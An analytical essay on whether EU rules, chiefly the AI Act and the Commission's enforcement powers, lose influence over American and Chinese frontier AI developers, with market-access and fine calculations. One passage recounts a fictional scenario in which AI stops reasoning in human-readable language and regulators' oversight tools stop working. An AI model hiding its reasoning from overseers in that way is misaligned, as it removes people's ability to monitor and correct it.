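# Do rule-makers without frontier AI developers lose influence as AI advances?

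## How European rules can bind companies based elsewhere

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies directly in every member state. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding tools and software agents, and puts its heaviest duties on the providers of the most capable ones. Nearly all frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, have their headquarters in the United States or China, so the EU is mostly regulating foreign companies. People disagree about whether its influence over them will shrink as the models improve, which is a separate question from how much influence it has now.

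The American developers are chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and xAI. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, but its owner is American and the UK has left the EU. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI train strong models and publish many of them for download. The EU's contender is Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, whose general-purpose models trail those of the American leaders. When the AI Act was new, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, counted only "a handful of companies" developing models in the Act's top category, in a set of questions and answers titled *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

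Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 54 requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, whom the authorities can contact. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the law does not cover models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company that offers no model in Europe has no obligations under these rules. The EU's influence over a foreign developer is therefore market-access leverage, which comes from being able to keep a company out of a market it wants.

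### The Brussels Effect

A foreign company that sells in Europe has to follow European rules there. Many such companies follow the same rules in the rest of the world, although no treaty obliges them to. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of EU rules in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions that must all hold together for it to happen.

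The regulating jurisdiction needs a large market, but its influence over a given company depends on how much that company relies on that market. Bradford compares a producer's sales there with its sales at home and in third countries. An EU directive on scrapped cars, which restricts toxic heavy metals in vehicles, changed the practices of Japanese and Korean manufacturers because they had a strong presence in Europe. American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars there, barely reacted.

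It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning expert institutions with the authority to punish companies that do not comply. The EU's capacity varies a good deal by field. The Commission has imposed record fines on Microsoft and Intel under competition policy, but the member states have kept most of the authority over foreign and security policy.

The rules also have to be stricter than anyone else's on at least some point, since a company that meets the toughest standard will often meet the looser ones too. Europe's rules are not always the strictest. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which many people regarded as the highest standard of corporate governance in the world, so the EU could not lead on that subject.

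The fourth condition, inelastic targets, means that whatever the rules apply to cannot easily move away. Consumers stay in Europe whatever its rules on food or toys, so a company must follow those rules to sell to them. Capital is more mobile. Bradford observes that if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could move their business to financial centres elsewhere.

A jurisdiction that has all this can enforce its rules on foreign companies within its own borders. For those rules to affect what a company does elsewhere, its product or conduct must also be non-divisible, meaning that keeping a separate version for each market is impossible or not worth the money. Sometimes the reason is legal. In 2001 the Commission prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which ended the deal worldwide even though the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies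 cannot merge in only some countries. More often the reason is cost or technology. DVDs, by contrast, were divisible, because region codes let film distributors treat each market separately, so no single region's rules had to apply everywhere. Bradford also warns that companies have an incentive to invent ways of dividing what they cannot divide today, which matters for software.

Governments choose three of these conditions: how much capacity to build, how strict to be, and what to regulate. The other two, dependence on the market and non-divisibility, come mostly from the world economy and from technology. Progress in AI could therefore weaken or strengthen those two conditions even if European law does not change.

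Bradford distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the de facto effect, companies follow an EU rule worldwide although only the EU requires it. In the de jure effect, other governments write laws modelled on an EU rule. In her original account, the first leads to the second because exporters that have already paid to comply lobby their own governments to put the same burden on domestic rivals. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) added that EU laws are detailed and exist in many languages, which makes them convenient templates for a country with fewer lawyers and officials to spare.

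The best-known digital example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, writes that it inspired California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's 2020 data protection law, and that Apple and Google adopted its standards globally. Both forms of the effect are distinct from compliance inside Europe. A developer can obey the AI Act for its European customers and change nothing for anyone else, and a foreign parliament can copy the Act even if the EU has no power over any developer.

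### An early forecast for AI

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied this theory to AI at length. It came out that August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and relied mainly on the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021. That draft had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models and concentrated on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, medical devices and border control, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Much of the paper's forecast therefore concerns parts of the law other than the rules for general-purpose models, which were added later.

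Their model of the de facto effect has a company take two decisions. It first decides whether to stay in the European market at all. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the EU-compliant version abroad as well, or to build a second version for places with looser rules. Counting only sales outside the EU, one version for everyone is the more profitable choice when

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

Here R₁ is the revenue from the compliant version and V₁ is the compliance cost that grows with sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for the second version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules separately, and D is the duplication cost of maintaining two products. The company has already paid the fixed cost of European compliance, so that cost is left out.

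For AI, much depends on D. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for cases where compliance changes something fundamental early in development, so that a company would have to run two lines of technology in parallel. A rule that affected how a developer trains a large model would have this effect, whereas a developer can comply with a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines by adding a notice only for European users.

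They tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the Act. They expected companies to apply the rules abroad in medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology. They thought this less likely for government uses and credit scoring, because those markets are more regional. For general AI systems and foundation models (then the term for large models that serve as a base for many products), they thought a de facto effect likely in some cases. It would depend on whether lawmakers brought such models into the Act (which has since happened), how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance required early forking, meaning separate EU and non-EU versions from early in development.

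They thought China was more likely than the US to imitate EU law, given its record of borrowing from EU statutes, though they did not expect the Chinese government to restrain its own use of AI. They saw little prospect of US federal legislation similar to Europe's, but thought states such as California were more likely to pass it. Their case rested partly on Europe's share of the world market for AI, which they put at 15% or more, and they noted that a costly AI Act could reduce that share.

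Crum, writing three years later, is doubtful. He argues that privacy was a well-understood problem before the GDPR, whereas the risks of AI are so uncertain that regulators everywhere are still experimenting. He expects governments to watch one another and copy selectively, with the EU as one source among several. He also thinks that AI companies may want regulation because it makes customers trust their products, and that the AI market may turn out less concentrated than that of the internet platforms. This last point fits AI applications better than frontier models, which few companies can afford to train. Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis suggests that a market of a few multinational companies makes the de facto effect more likely. Crum's political argument is stronger. He observes that since Donald Trump's re-election the US government has identified closely with its technology companies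 and pushed back against European enforcement, a possibility the 2022 forecast did not account for.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The final Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers, mainly by training compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as additions or multiplications. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, generates language, images or video, and can perform a wide range of tasks (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The compute threshold is indicative, so models above or below it can be exceptions.

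The upper tier covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to belong in this tier once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

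Because compute is only a stand-in for capability, Article 51 lets the Commission place a model in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must also amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance when better algorithms achieve more with less compute. The definition can therefore stay current as models advance, provided that the Commission can tell which models are advanced.

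Providers in both tiers have duties under Article 53. They must draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models in the lower tier escape some of this. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
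- assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models;
- recording serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out in more detail what these broad phrases require. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers, and a third, on safety and security, is for those whose models carry systemic risk. Under the third, signatories commit to writing down how they will identify and limit such risks and to reporting to the AI Office on each model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other providers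 must do so by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. The Act treats the Code as an interim measure until European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard whose users are legally presumed to comply.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models and acts through the AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. The Commission can do the following.

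- Under Article 91 it can send a request for information, a formal demand for a provider's documentation or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* reproduces the wording, which lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the company first.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, either because the information it received was insufficient or in order to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
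- Under Article 93 it can request measures. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* runs from steps to comply with the basic duties, through mitigation where an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, to restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.
- Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

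The fines also help enforce the other three powers. Under activeMind.legal's *Article 101*, a provider can be fined if it intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or disregards a requested measure. When the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they covered OpenAI and Anthropic and that the Commission could evaluate models before release. But Article 92 does not mention release, and nothing in the Act requires a developer to get the Commission's approval before launching a model.

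For any company with a turnover above 500 million euros, the percentage determines the maximum fine. A developer with worldwide sales of 20 billion euros could face a fine of up to 600 million, whatever share of those sales came from Europe. Exclusion from the European market, by contrast, costs the developer only what it would have earned there.

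## The argument and its premises

Several writers have argued that powers like the Commission's will matter less as AI models improve, but each makes only part of the argument. Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* comes closest to making all of it. Leicht writes about middle powers, meaning states with economic or technical weight but no leading frontier developer. He expects their attempts to steer American and Chinese developers to "grow even less effective over time". The version below combines his argument with points from other writers.

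1. Regulators know less than developers about the most capable models, and the gap widens as the models improve.
2. Developers depend less and less on European revenue.
3. The most important uses increasingly fall under national-security exemptions, which are clauses that take military, defence or national-security uses out of a law's scope.
4. The developers' home state controls them more and more closely, and values them for more than their sales.
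5. Therefore, rules made elsewhere shape frontier AI less and less.

The conclusion follows from the four premises only if nothing else makes up for the loss, an assumption these writers mostly leave unstated. Technical standards, expertise or joint action with other states might make up for it.

### What counts as influence

A rule has influence if it causes a developer or government to do something they would not otherwise have done. Four forms of this influence can be checked.

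- **Changing how a model is built.** A developer trains, tests or protects a model differently because of an EU rule. Leicht accepts that conditions for entering a vital market can have this effect, since developing a wholly separate AI product for that market is not feasible.
- **Obtaining information.** The AI Office receives documents, test results or access that the developer would not otherwise have given. Leicht doubts that the EU gains much here beyond what SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, already provides.
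- **Delaying or blocking a release.** A model comes out later, or not at all, because of an EU rule. A delay in Europe alone is a smaller effect than a delay everywhere.
- **Shaping other states' rules.** This is the de jure effect.

According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, nearly half of the companies that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. This shows that they are paying attention to the Act, but not that they have changed anything because of it. Counting blocked releases, on the other hand, would miss much of Europe's influence, which Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues works through evaluations, documentation and incident reports that regulators elsewhere can reuse.

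The conclusion is that influence falls as AI capabilities rise. Suppose that in 2026 the AI Office obtains a useful safety report on each leading model and prompts one or two small changes, and that in 2030 it does the same with far more capable models. Critics could fairly call that influence small, but the conclusion would still be false, because influence would not have fallen. Much of the scepticism about Brussels concerns only how much influence it has, not whether that influence is falling. *Will the EU regulations on AI matter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the objection that, apart from the GDPR and perhaps rules on machinery, there is little evidence that EU decisions on digital technology matter much abroad. If that is right, the EU's influence was small to begin with and could not fall by much.

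### The premises one at a time

Only the second half of the first premise supports a decline. Carmakers and drug companies also know more about their products than regulators do, and governments regulate them anyway. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a "growing power gap" between AI companies and European regulators, who depend on the companies to volunteer access, and adds that Europe's lack of frontier companies widens the gap. In *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published in June 2026, Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues also blame the regulators' own habits. They write that data-protection rules bar most European civil servants from using frontier systems, and that few civil servants can code.

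In their story, AI stops reasoning in human-readable language in 2028, and the regulators' oversight tools stop working. But that change would hamper developers too, so it would widen the gap only if developers had better tools than regulators. The premise would look doubtful if European testers kept finding serious faults that developers had missed in each new generation of models, or if the AI Office received more complete evidence about newer models than about older ones.

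*Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, a list of arguments from early 2022, gives a version of the second premise. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) Though its overall view is that the EU is relevant, it argues that without a lead in some part of AI, the EU's "field share" (its share of the market, talent, publications and intellectual property) declines. If EU policies matter in proportion to that share, their influence declines too. That condition is doubtful, since Bradford's theory relies on what Europe buys, and a region can buy a great deal of something it does not make. The Recursive's *You can’t regulate your way to AI sovereignty* gives a more specific reason. Access to the European market was a strong incentive in privacy and competition policy, but frontier AI depends on physical infrastructure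 that is difficult to replicate. A developer without enough computing capacity to serve everyone might lose little by turning Europeans away.

A company's dependence on Europe can be measured by the share of its revenue that comes from there or by the amount, and one can rise while the other falls. The amount matters more to a company deciding whether to stay. Under Siegmann and Anderljung's model, a company with larger sales elsewhere can more easily afford a second version of its product for those markets, so a falling European share would weaken the de facto effect even if the company stayed. A steady or rising share would count against the premise. If European sales grew faster than the cost of compliance, the premise would be a weaker reason to expect companies to leave.

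*The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) points out the fact behind the third premise, that Article 2 of the AI Act excludes national-security uses. The 2022 list adds that the EU has no equivalent of the American defence and intelligence agencies that might host AGI research, and calls this "not a temporary but a structural situation". A weakness that was always there cannot by itself explain a decline. Influence falls only if frontier work, or the uses that matter most, shift towards armies and intelligence services. If the most capable models continue to appear first as commercial products in Europe, and governments use much the same models, the Act's duties will still apply to the commercial versions and the premise will give the argument much less support.

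On the fourth premise, Leicht writes that if a provision of the Code of Practice becomes too annoying for a developer, the company can "quickly enlist the US administration" to get around it. He expects this to get worse. Laws that use a consumer market to change foreign companies' behaviour, he argues, work best the first time, when mid-level officials can settle the details quietly and companies build compliance routines before politicians take much notice. The GDPR had that advantage, but each later law meets resistance sooner, and both AI and European technology regulation are now prominent political issues. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European rules for American AI companies.

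American hostility to European technology law extends to social media and competition rules, and it could reduce the EU's influence over AI even if the models stopped improving. The link to capability is stronger when governments value the models themselves. Hendrix (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru*, notes that within days of the publication of *Europe 2031*, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced model, a step the scenario had placed in 2029. The government lifted the order at the end of June. The premise would be less plausible if a leading developer made an expensive change for Europe over Washington's objections, or if Washington relaxed its control as models became more capable.

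### How the premises fit together

Premises 3 and 4 partly share a cause. If models become important to armies, more of their uses fall outside civilian law and the US government takes a closer interest in the companies. Evidence of military value supports both premises, but it is only one piece of evidence. The first two premises are also more likely to hold if premise 4 does. A government that treats a model as secret can stop its developer from showing it to foreign officials, and government contracts can replace some sales abroad.

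The knowledge gap and the dependence on European revenue can change independently. A developer might earn almost nothing in Europe and still publish detailed test results, or earn a lot there and reveal as little as possible. But a developer that wants European customers has a reason to answer a request for information, so as long as developers need the European market, the Commission can use it to narrow the knowledge gap.

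None of the four premises bears directly on whether other governments copy EU law. Crum attributes such copying to the EU's reputation as a regulator rather than to the size of its market. So even if all four premises are true, they firmly support the conclusion only for the other three forms of influence. The lobbying by exporters that Bradford described may link the premises to copying, because fewer companies would have a reason to lobby if fewer were complying with EU rules. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, finds few copies of the Act so far, but that too is evidence about the current level of copying, not about whether it is changing.

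### The case that Europe is doing this to itself

In the Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025), Zach Meyers rejects the second premise. He argues that the most important importers set the rules of cross-border trade, whatever the size of their economies. Europe takes about 30% of the world's service imports, and its share was still rising in 2023. Digital companies also struggle to replace European sales. A manufacturer that dislikes EU rules can try to sell its goods in another country, but an online service can already add users almost everywhere at very little extra cost. Any revenue it gives up in Europe is therefore lost.

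Meyers blames any decline on lawmakers who have become over-confident. They make some demands that other countries will not meet, such as proposed rules favouring cloud services immune to foreign governments' requests for data. Other rules annoy users, which gives companies a reason to apply them only in Europe. Meta, for example, did not extend its European paid-subscription versions of Facebook and Instagram to other regions. The EU has also passed more than a hundred digital laws in recent years, often in a hurry, and Meyers thinks doubts about their quality will make foreign governments less willing to copy them.

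He was writing in January 2025, mostly about services that cost very little per additional user. Frontier models differ because every answer uses computing capacity, and when capacity is short, a developer can sell to Americans what it does not sell to Europeans. His objection to premise 2 is therefore weaker while chips are scarce than it would be if they became plentiful. It does not apply to the knowledge gap or the national-security exemptions.

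Others worry about the opposite mistake of giving up good rules. In *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (August 2025, reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune), Bradford wrote that the Brussels Effect "could at least partly hold" for AI, but that Europe would have to withstand both American pressure and the growing number of European companies and lawmakers who want looser AI rules. According to the abstract of Bradford (2026), *How Technology Is Reshaping World Order*, Europe has "a strong hand" but must be prepared to play its cards. Csernatoni warns that by loosening its rules the EU could lose both technological autonomy and "regulatory sway". CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* describes competitiveness as the EU's new priority and reports growing doubts in Brussels about the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

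Self-inflicted decline is hard to tell from decline under pressure. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* describes both in the EU, which has deferred its rules for high-risk AI by sixteen months and faces American trade retaliation when it enforces its competition law. If EU officials delay a rule because they fear tariffs, their decision is partly a result of American pressure.

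Comparing the EU's influence across fields would help test the argument from capabilities. If the EU loses influence over app stores and online advertising as quickly as over frontier models, bad lawmaking or general American hostility is the more likely explanation. If its influence declines faster over AI, and fastest over the most capable models, that would support the argument.

### A weak form and a strong form

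The weak form of the argument is that European influence will fall unless Europe acts, and the strong form is that it will fall whatever Europe does.

Most of these writers hold something close to the weak form. *Europe 2031* calls for tens of gigawatts of computing capacity in Europe and a coalition of middle powers that could use their positions in the AI supply chain to demand access or safer models. Csernatoni wants an ambitious industrial policy alongside regulation. Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* says that shaping global AI governance requires the technical capacity to develop and evaluate frontier systems independently. Even Leicht thinks that middle powers might affect AI development again if they first became stronger. He proposes that they build frontier models together in an interview titled *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*.

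The weak form of the argument is hard to refute. If Europe's influence holds up, supporters of the argument can say that Europe acted, and if it falls, they can say that Europe did too little. To test the argument, someone has to name the measures and a date in advance.

The strong form of the argument needs premises about conditions that Europe cannot change. The EU could narrow the knowledge gap by hiring engineers and paying for independent tests, and it could make its market more valuable by buying more AI. It has much less say over how foreign armies use models or how Washington treats American companies, so the strong form rests mainly on premises 3 and 4. The 2022 list comes close to the strong form on military research. It reports that even the most optimistic experts expected no meaningful EU-wide security system within ten years, and it adds that such a system probably wouldn't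 have much influence over foreign military projects anyway.

A legal critique from the University of Southampton, *Trump’s EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the ‘Brussels Effect’*, gives a reason to extend the strong form to markets. Foreign companies make a commercial decision when they adopt European standards worldwide, and the market forces behind that decision "come and go, wholly outside the EU's power". But these forces could also move in Europe's favour, so Europe's lack of control over them does not imply that its influence will decline. The strong form would fail if a European measure restored lost influence over the leading developers and kept it while their models continued to improve.

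## What developers would lose by leaving the European market

The second premise is that developers rely less and less on European revenue. Whether it holds depends on what a company would lose if it stopped selling there. A developer that dislikes an EU rule can comply worldwide, release a separate European version, break the rule and risk a fine, or withhold its product from Europe temporarily or permanently.

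### A model of the decision

A developer that intends to obey the law will stay in Europe if

E − A > C

Here E is what the company earns from European customers in a year, after every cost except computing and compliance. A is the most that the computing capacity serving those customers could earn or save in another use. C is the cost of complying either worldwide or through a separate version, whichever is cheaper.

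The difference E − A measures market-access leverage because it is the highest compliance cost that the company would accept rather than leave. If E is $1 billion and the same chips could make $400 million elsewhere, the company would accept a rule that cost it $500 million a year but would leave over one that cost $700 million.

Whether it is cheaper for a developer to follow a European rule worldwide or only in Europe depends on the rule. Complying worldwide can lose it sales in other countries if the rule delays or restricts its product. A safety report written for Brussels costs almost nothing to reuse, so the developer has little reason to keep a separate version of the product without one. But a rule that delays every release by a month is much more expensive to apply everywhere than only in Europe.

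The expected cost of breaking a rule is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A one-in-five chance of a $100 million fine has an expected cost of $20 million, which may be less than the cost of complying. But the Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so a developer that ignores the rules may only postpone the choice between complying and leaving. A developer that delays a launch gives up a few months of E − A, but can use that time to find out what regulators will insist on.

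All this assumes that the company cares only about profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, describes a company that must balance its stockholders' interests against a mission of responsible AI development. Its seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Owners like these could stay in Europe under a rule that cost more than E − A, or leave over one that cost less.

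### Scarce and idle computing capacity

The value of A depends on whether other customers want the chips. Suppose a developer uses 100 million chip-hours a year to serve Europeans, who pay $10 for each. If Americans on a waiting list would pay $9, leaving Europe costs the developer $100 million a year. If nobody is waiting and the chips would sit idle, leaving costs it $1 billion. If complying with a European rule cost $300 million a year, the developer would leave in the first case and comply in the second, even though its European sales are the same in both.

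Anthropic was so short of computing capacity in 2026 that it paid higher prices to get more at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's amended filing of 2 November, which covers July to September. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in that quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The company had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, and it attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to this spending and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

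Europe also keeps some leverage when computing capacity is scarce, because developers can rent more on the short-term market. A developer that does so can serve European customers without giving up American ones, at the cost of the short-term rent. Scarcity removes Europe's leverage entirely only if no more capacity is available or if Europeans pay less than the rent.

The savings from leaving Europe also depend on whether a developer can cancel its contracts for computing power. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that from 2027 Anthropic can end its lease of computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice. If it stopped serving Europeans from those machines, it could save the rent. Under contracts it can't cancel, it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, so it would save nothing by leaving and would need to find another use for the chips.

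### Europe's share of revenue, and the amount

According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), the US accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion. That leaves a little over a third, or more than $1.5 billion, for all other countries, including the UK, Japan and India. The EU's share must be smaller than a third, but Reuters gives no separate figure for Europe, so the calculations below use 10%, 15% and 20%.

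User numbers would give a very different impression, because a few large companies can matter more to revenue than millions of people with free accounts. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, came from outside the US in September 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But subscriptions brought in only $789 million that year, while customers who pay by usage brought in about $3.8 billion.

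The revenue figures may understate Europe's importance in another way. Microsoft agreed in September 2025 to put Claude into its Copilot assistant, and its payments to Anthropic may count as American revenue even when the user is in Lyon. A multinational customer might also prefer a supplier whose models all its offices can use, so a developer that left Europe could lose some business outside Europe too.

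The best evidence on the trend in 2025 is a statement Anthropic made that November, quoted in CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*, that Europe, the Middle East and Africa had become its fastest-growing region. Run-rate revenue there, which projects recent sales over a full year, had grown more than ninefold in twelve months. The region's share of Anthropic's revenue therefore rose, but probably only slightly, because the whole company grew at a similar pace. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, estimates that the company's run-rate revenue went from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end. The region is also much larger than the EU.

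Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in 2026 that the EU's share of it could easily have fallen while the amount rose. The company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Sales outside the US would have matched their 2025 total even if their share had fallen from over a third to about 5%. If the EU's share had fallen from 15% to 10%, EU revenue would still have risen from about $690 million in all of 2025 to $3.3 billion in nine months.

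OpenAI's growth in Europe also looks different depending on whether one measures users or spending. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, OpenAI must publish user numbers. It reported an average of 41.3 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2025, and 120.4 million for the six months to September. But Deutsche Bank found that total European spending on ChatGPT was flat in 2025.

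Neither figure gives OpenAI's European revenue. If 5% of those 120 million people paid $20 a month, their subscriptions would bring in about $1.4 billion a year. If 2% paid, the total would be less than $600 million. Sales to businesses and software developers would add to this. Free users could also become more valuable, since OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT, according to Sacra.

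These figures do not support the premise in its simplest form. Anthropic's European revenue almost certainly rose in 2026, even if its share fell, and flat consumer spending on OpenAI's products suggests stagnation in one part of its business, not decline. The better argument that developers depend less on Europe is that the chips have become more valuable in other uses.

### The fine and the cost of exclusion

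The 3% ceiling on fines applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. A decision against Anthropic in 2026 would therefore use its 2025 revenue, which Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts at $4.59 billion. The Commission could fine it at most about $138 million. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and at its third-quarter pace it took in $138 million about every 18 hours.

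The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's revenue, so it is small relative to current revenue when a company grows fast. If revenue grows elevenfold in a year, the maximum is less than 0.3% of the current year's revenue, though it rises the following year. A fine imposed on Anthropic in December 2026 could be at most $138 million. If its fourth quarter only equalled its third, its 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion, and a fine imposed in January 2027 could reach $1.5 billion. Google earns most of its money from advertising and other businesses, so 3% of its total turnover is much larger relative to its AI revenue.

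Under most assumptions, exclusion from the market would cost Anthropic more than either fine. The table below gives the yearly loss in billions of dollars, assuming annual revenue of about $68 billion, the third-quarter rate.

| Assumed EU share of revenue | Loss if the chips stand idle | Loss if Anthropic cancels short-term rentals instead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| 15% | 10.2 | 2.8 |
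| 20% | 13.6 | 3.7 |

The middle column is European revenue, since idle chips save nothing. The last column starts from the $9.86 billion that Sacra reports for the quarter's computing and infrastructure expense, counting the $5.0 billion of short-term computing as part of that total. The calculation is based on the assumptions that short-term capacity costs 50% more than long-term capacity and that Europeans use computing in proportion to what they pay. It also treats all of the company's computing as serving customers, which overstates the saving because some of it trains new models.

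Both columns leave out sales costs. Amazon and Google collect fees on Claude sales made through their cloud services. According to Reuters' analysis, these fees came to roughly $351 million in 2025, or about 8% of Anthropic's revenue. If Europe's share is 15%, saving fees at that rate would reduce either loss by about $0.8 billion a year.

By the table's figures for a 15% share, a $138 million fine would cost a company as much as five days of exclusion if its chips sat idle, or 18 days if it could cancel rentals. A $1.5 billion fine would cost as much as about eight weeks of exclusion with idle chips, or six and a half months with cancelled rentals. But if customers elsewhere were waiting to buy the same capacity at the same price, exclusion would cost almost nothing, and either fine would cost more.

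One year's sales may also understate what a developer would lose. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers together were spending nine times what they had spent a year earlier. A developer that left would give up this growth too, and its rivals could take it. Many companies already use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models appear. If one developer left over a costly rule, the others would gain more by staying, so it would be hard to keep all of them out of the market. But customers' ability to switch easily would also help a developer that wanted to return.

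The table suggests which rules Europe can enforce through access to its market. Two hundred compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, far below any figure in the table. A rule that delayed releases worldwide could cost far more. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If all that growth depended on new models, releasing each one a month later everywhere would cost about $1.8 billion a quarter, or $7.2 billion a year. That is an upper estimate, since customers also find new uses for old models, but it is well above the $2.8 billion that leaving Europe would cost if the company could cancel rentals. If Europe's share is 15%, the same delay there alone would cost about $1.1 billion a year, so the company would do better to delay releases only in Europe than to leave or delay them everywhere.

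### Products withheld or delayed in the EU

Technology companies have often taken that middle course. The table lists AI products from four of them.

| Product | First wide release | Release in the EU | How the delay ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard, now Gemini | March 2023, in the US and UK | July 2023 | Google added privacy controls and information for users |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023, in the US | March 2025 | Meta released a text-only version, not trained on EU users' data |
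| OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | OpenAI released it four weeks later |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple released it, but continued to withhold a related feature |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI released it after less than three months |

The reasons varied. Ireland's data-protection regulator, which supervises many American technology companies for the EU, had raised concerns about Bard and about Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act's requirement that its features work with other companies' products. At the end of 2025, Apple still had not given Europeans iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac.

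A developer with scarce capacity can lose little by delaying a European launch. Demand for Sora was so heavy on its first day that OpenAI temporarily stopped opening new accounts, so selling it in Europe that week would have brought in more customers than the company could serve. A delay is therefore weak evidence of a dispute over regulation unless the company or a regulator names one.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI made these changes to return to a market much smaller than the EU as a whole, but it did not have to build a different model.

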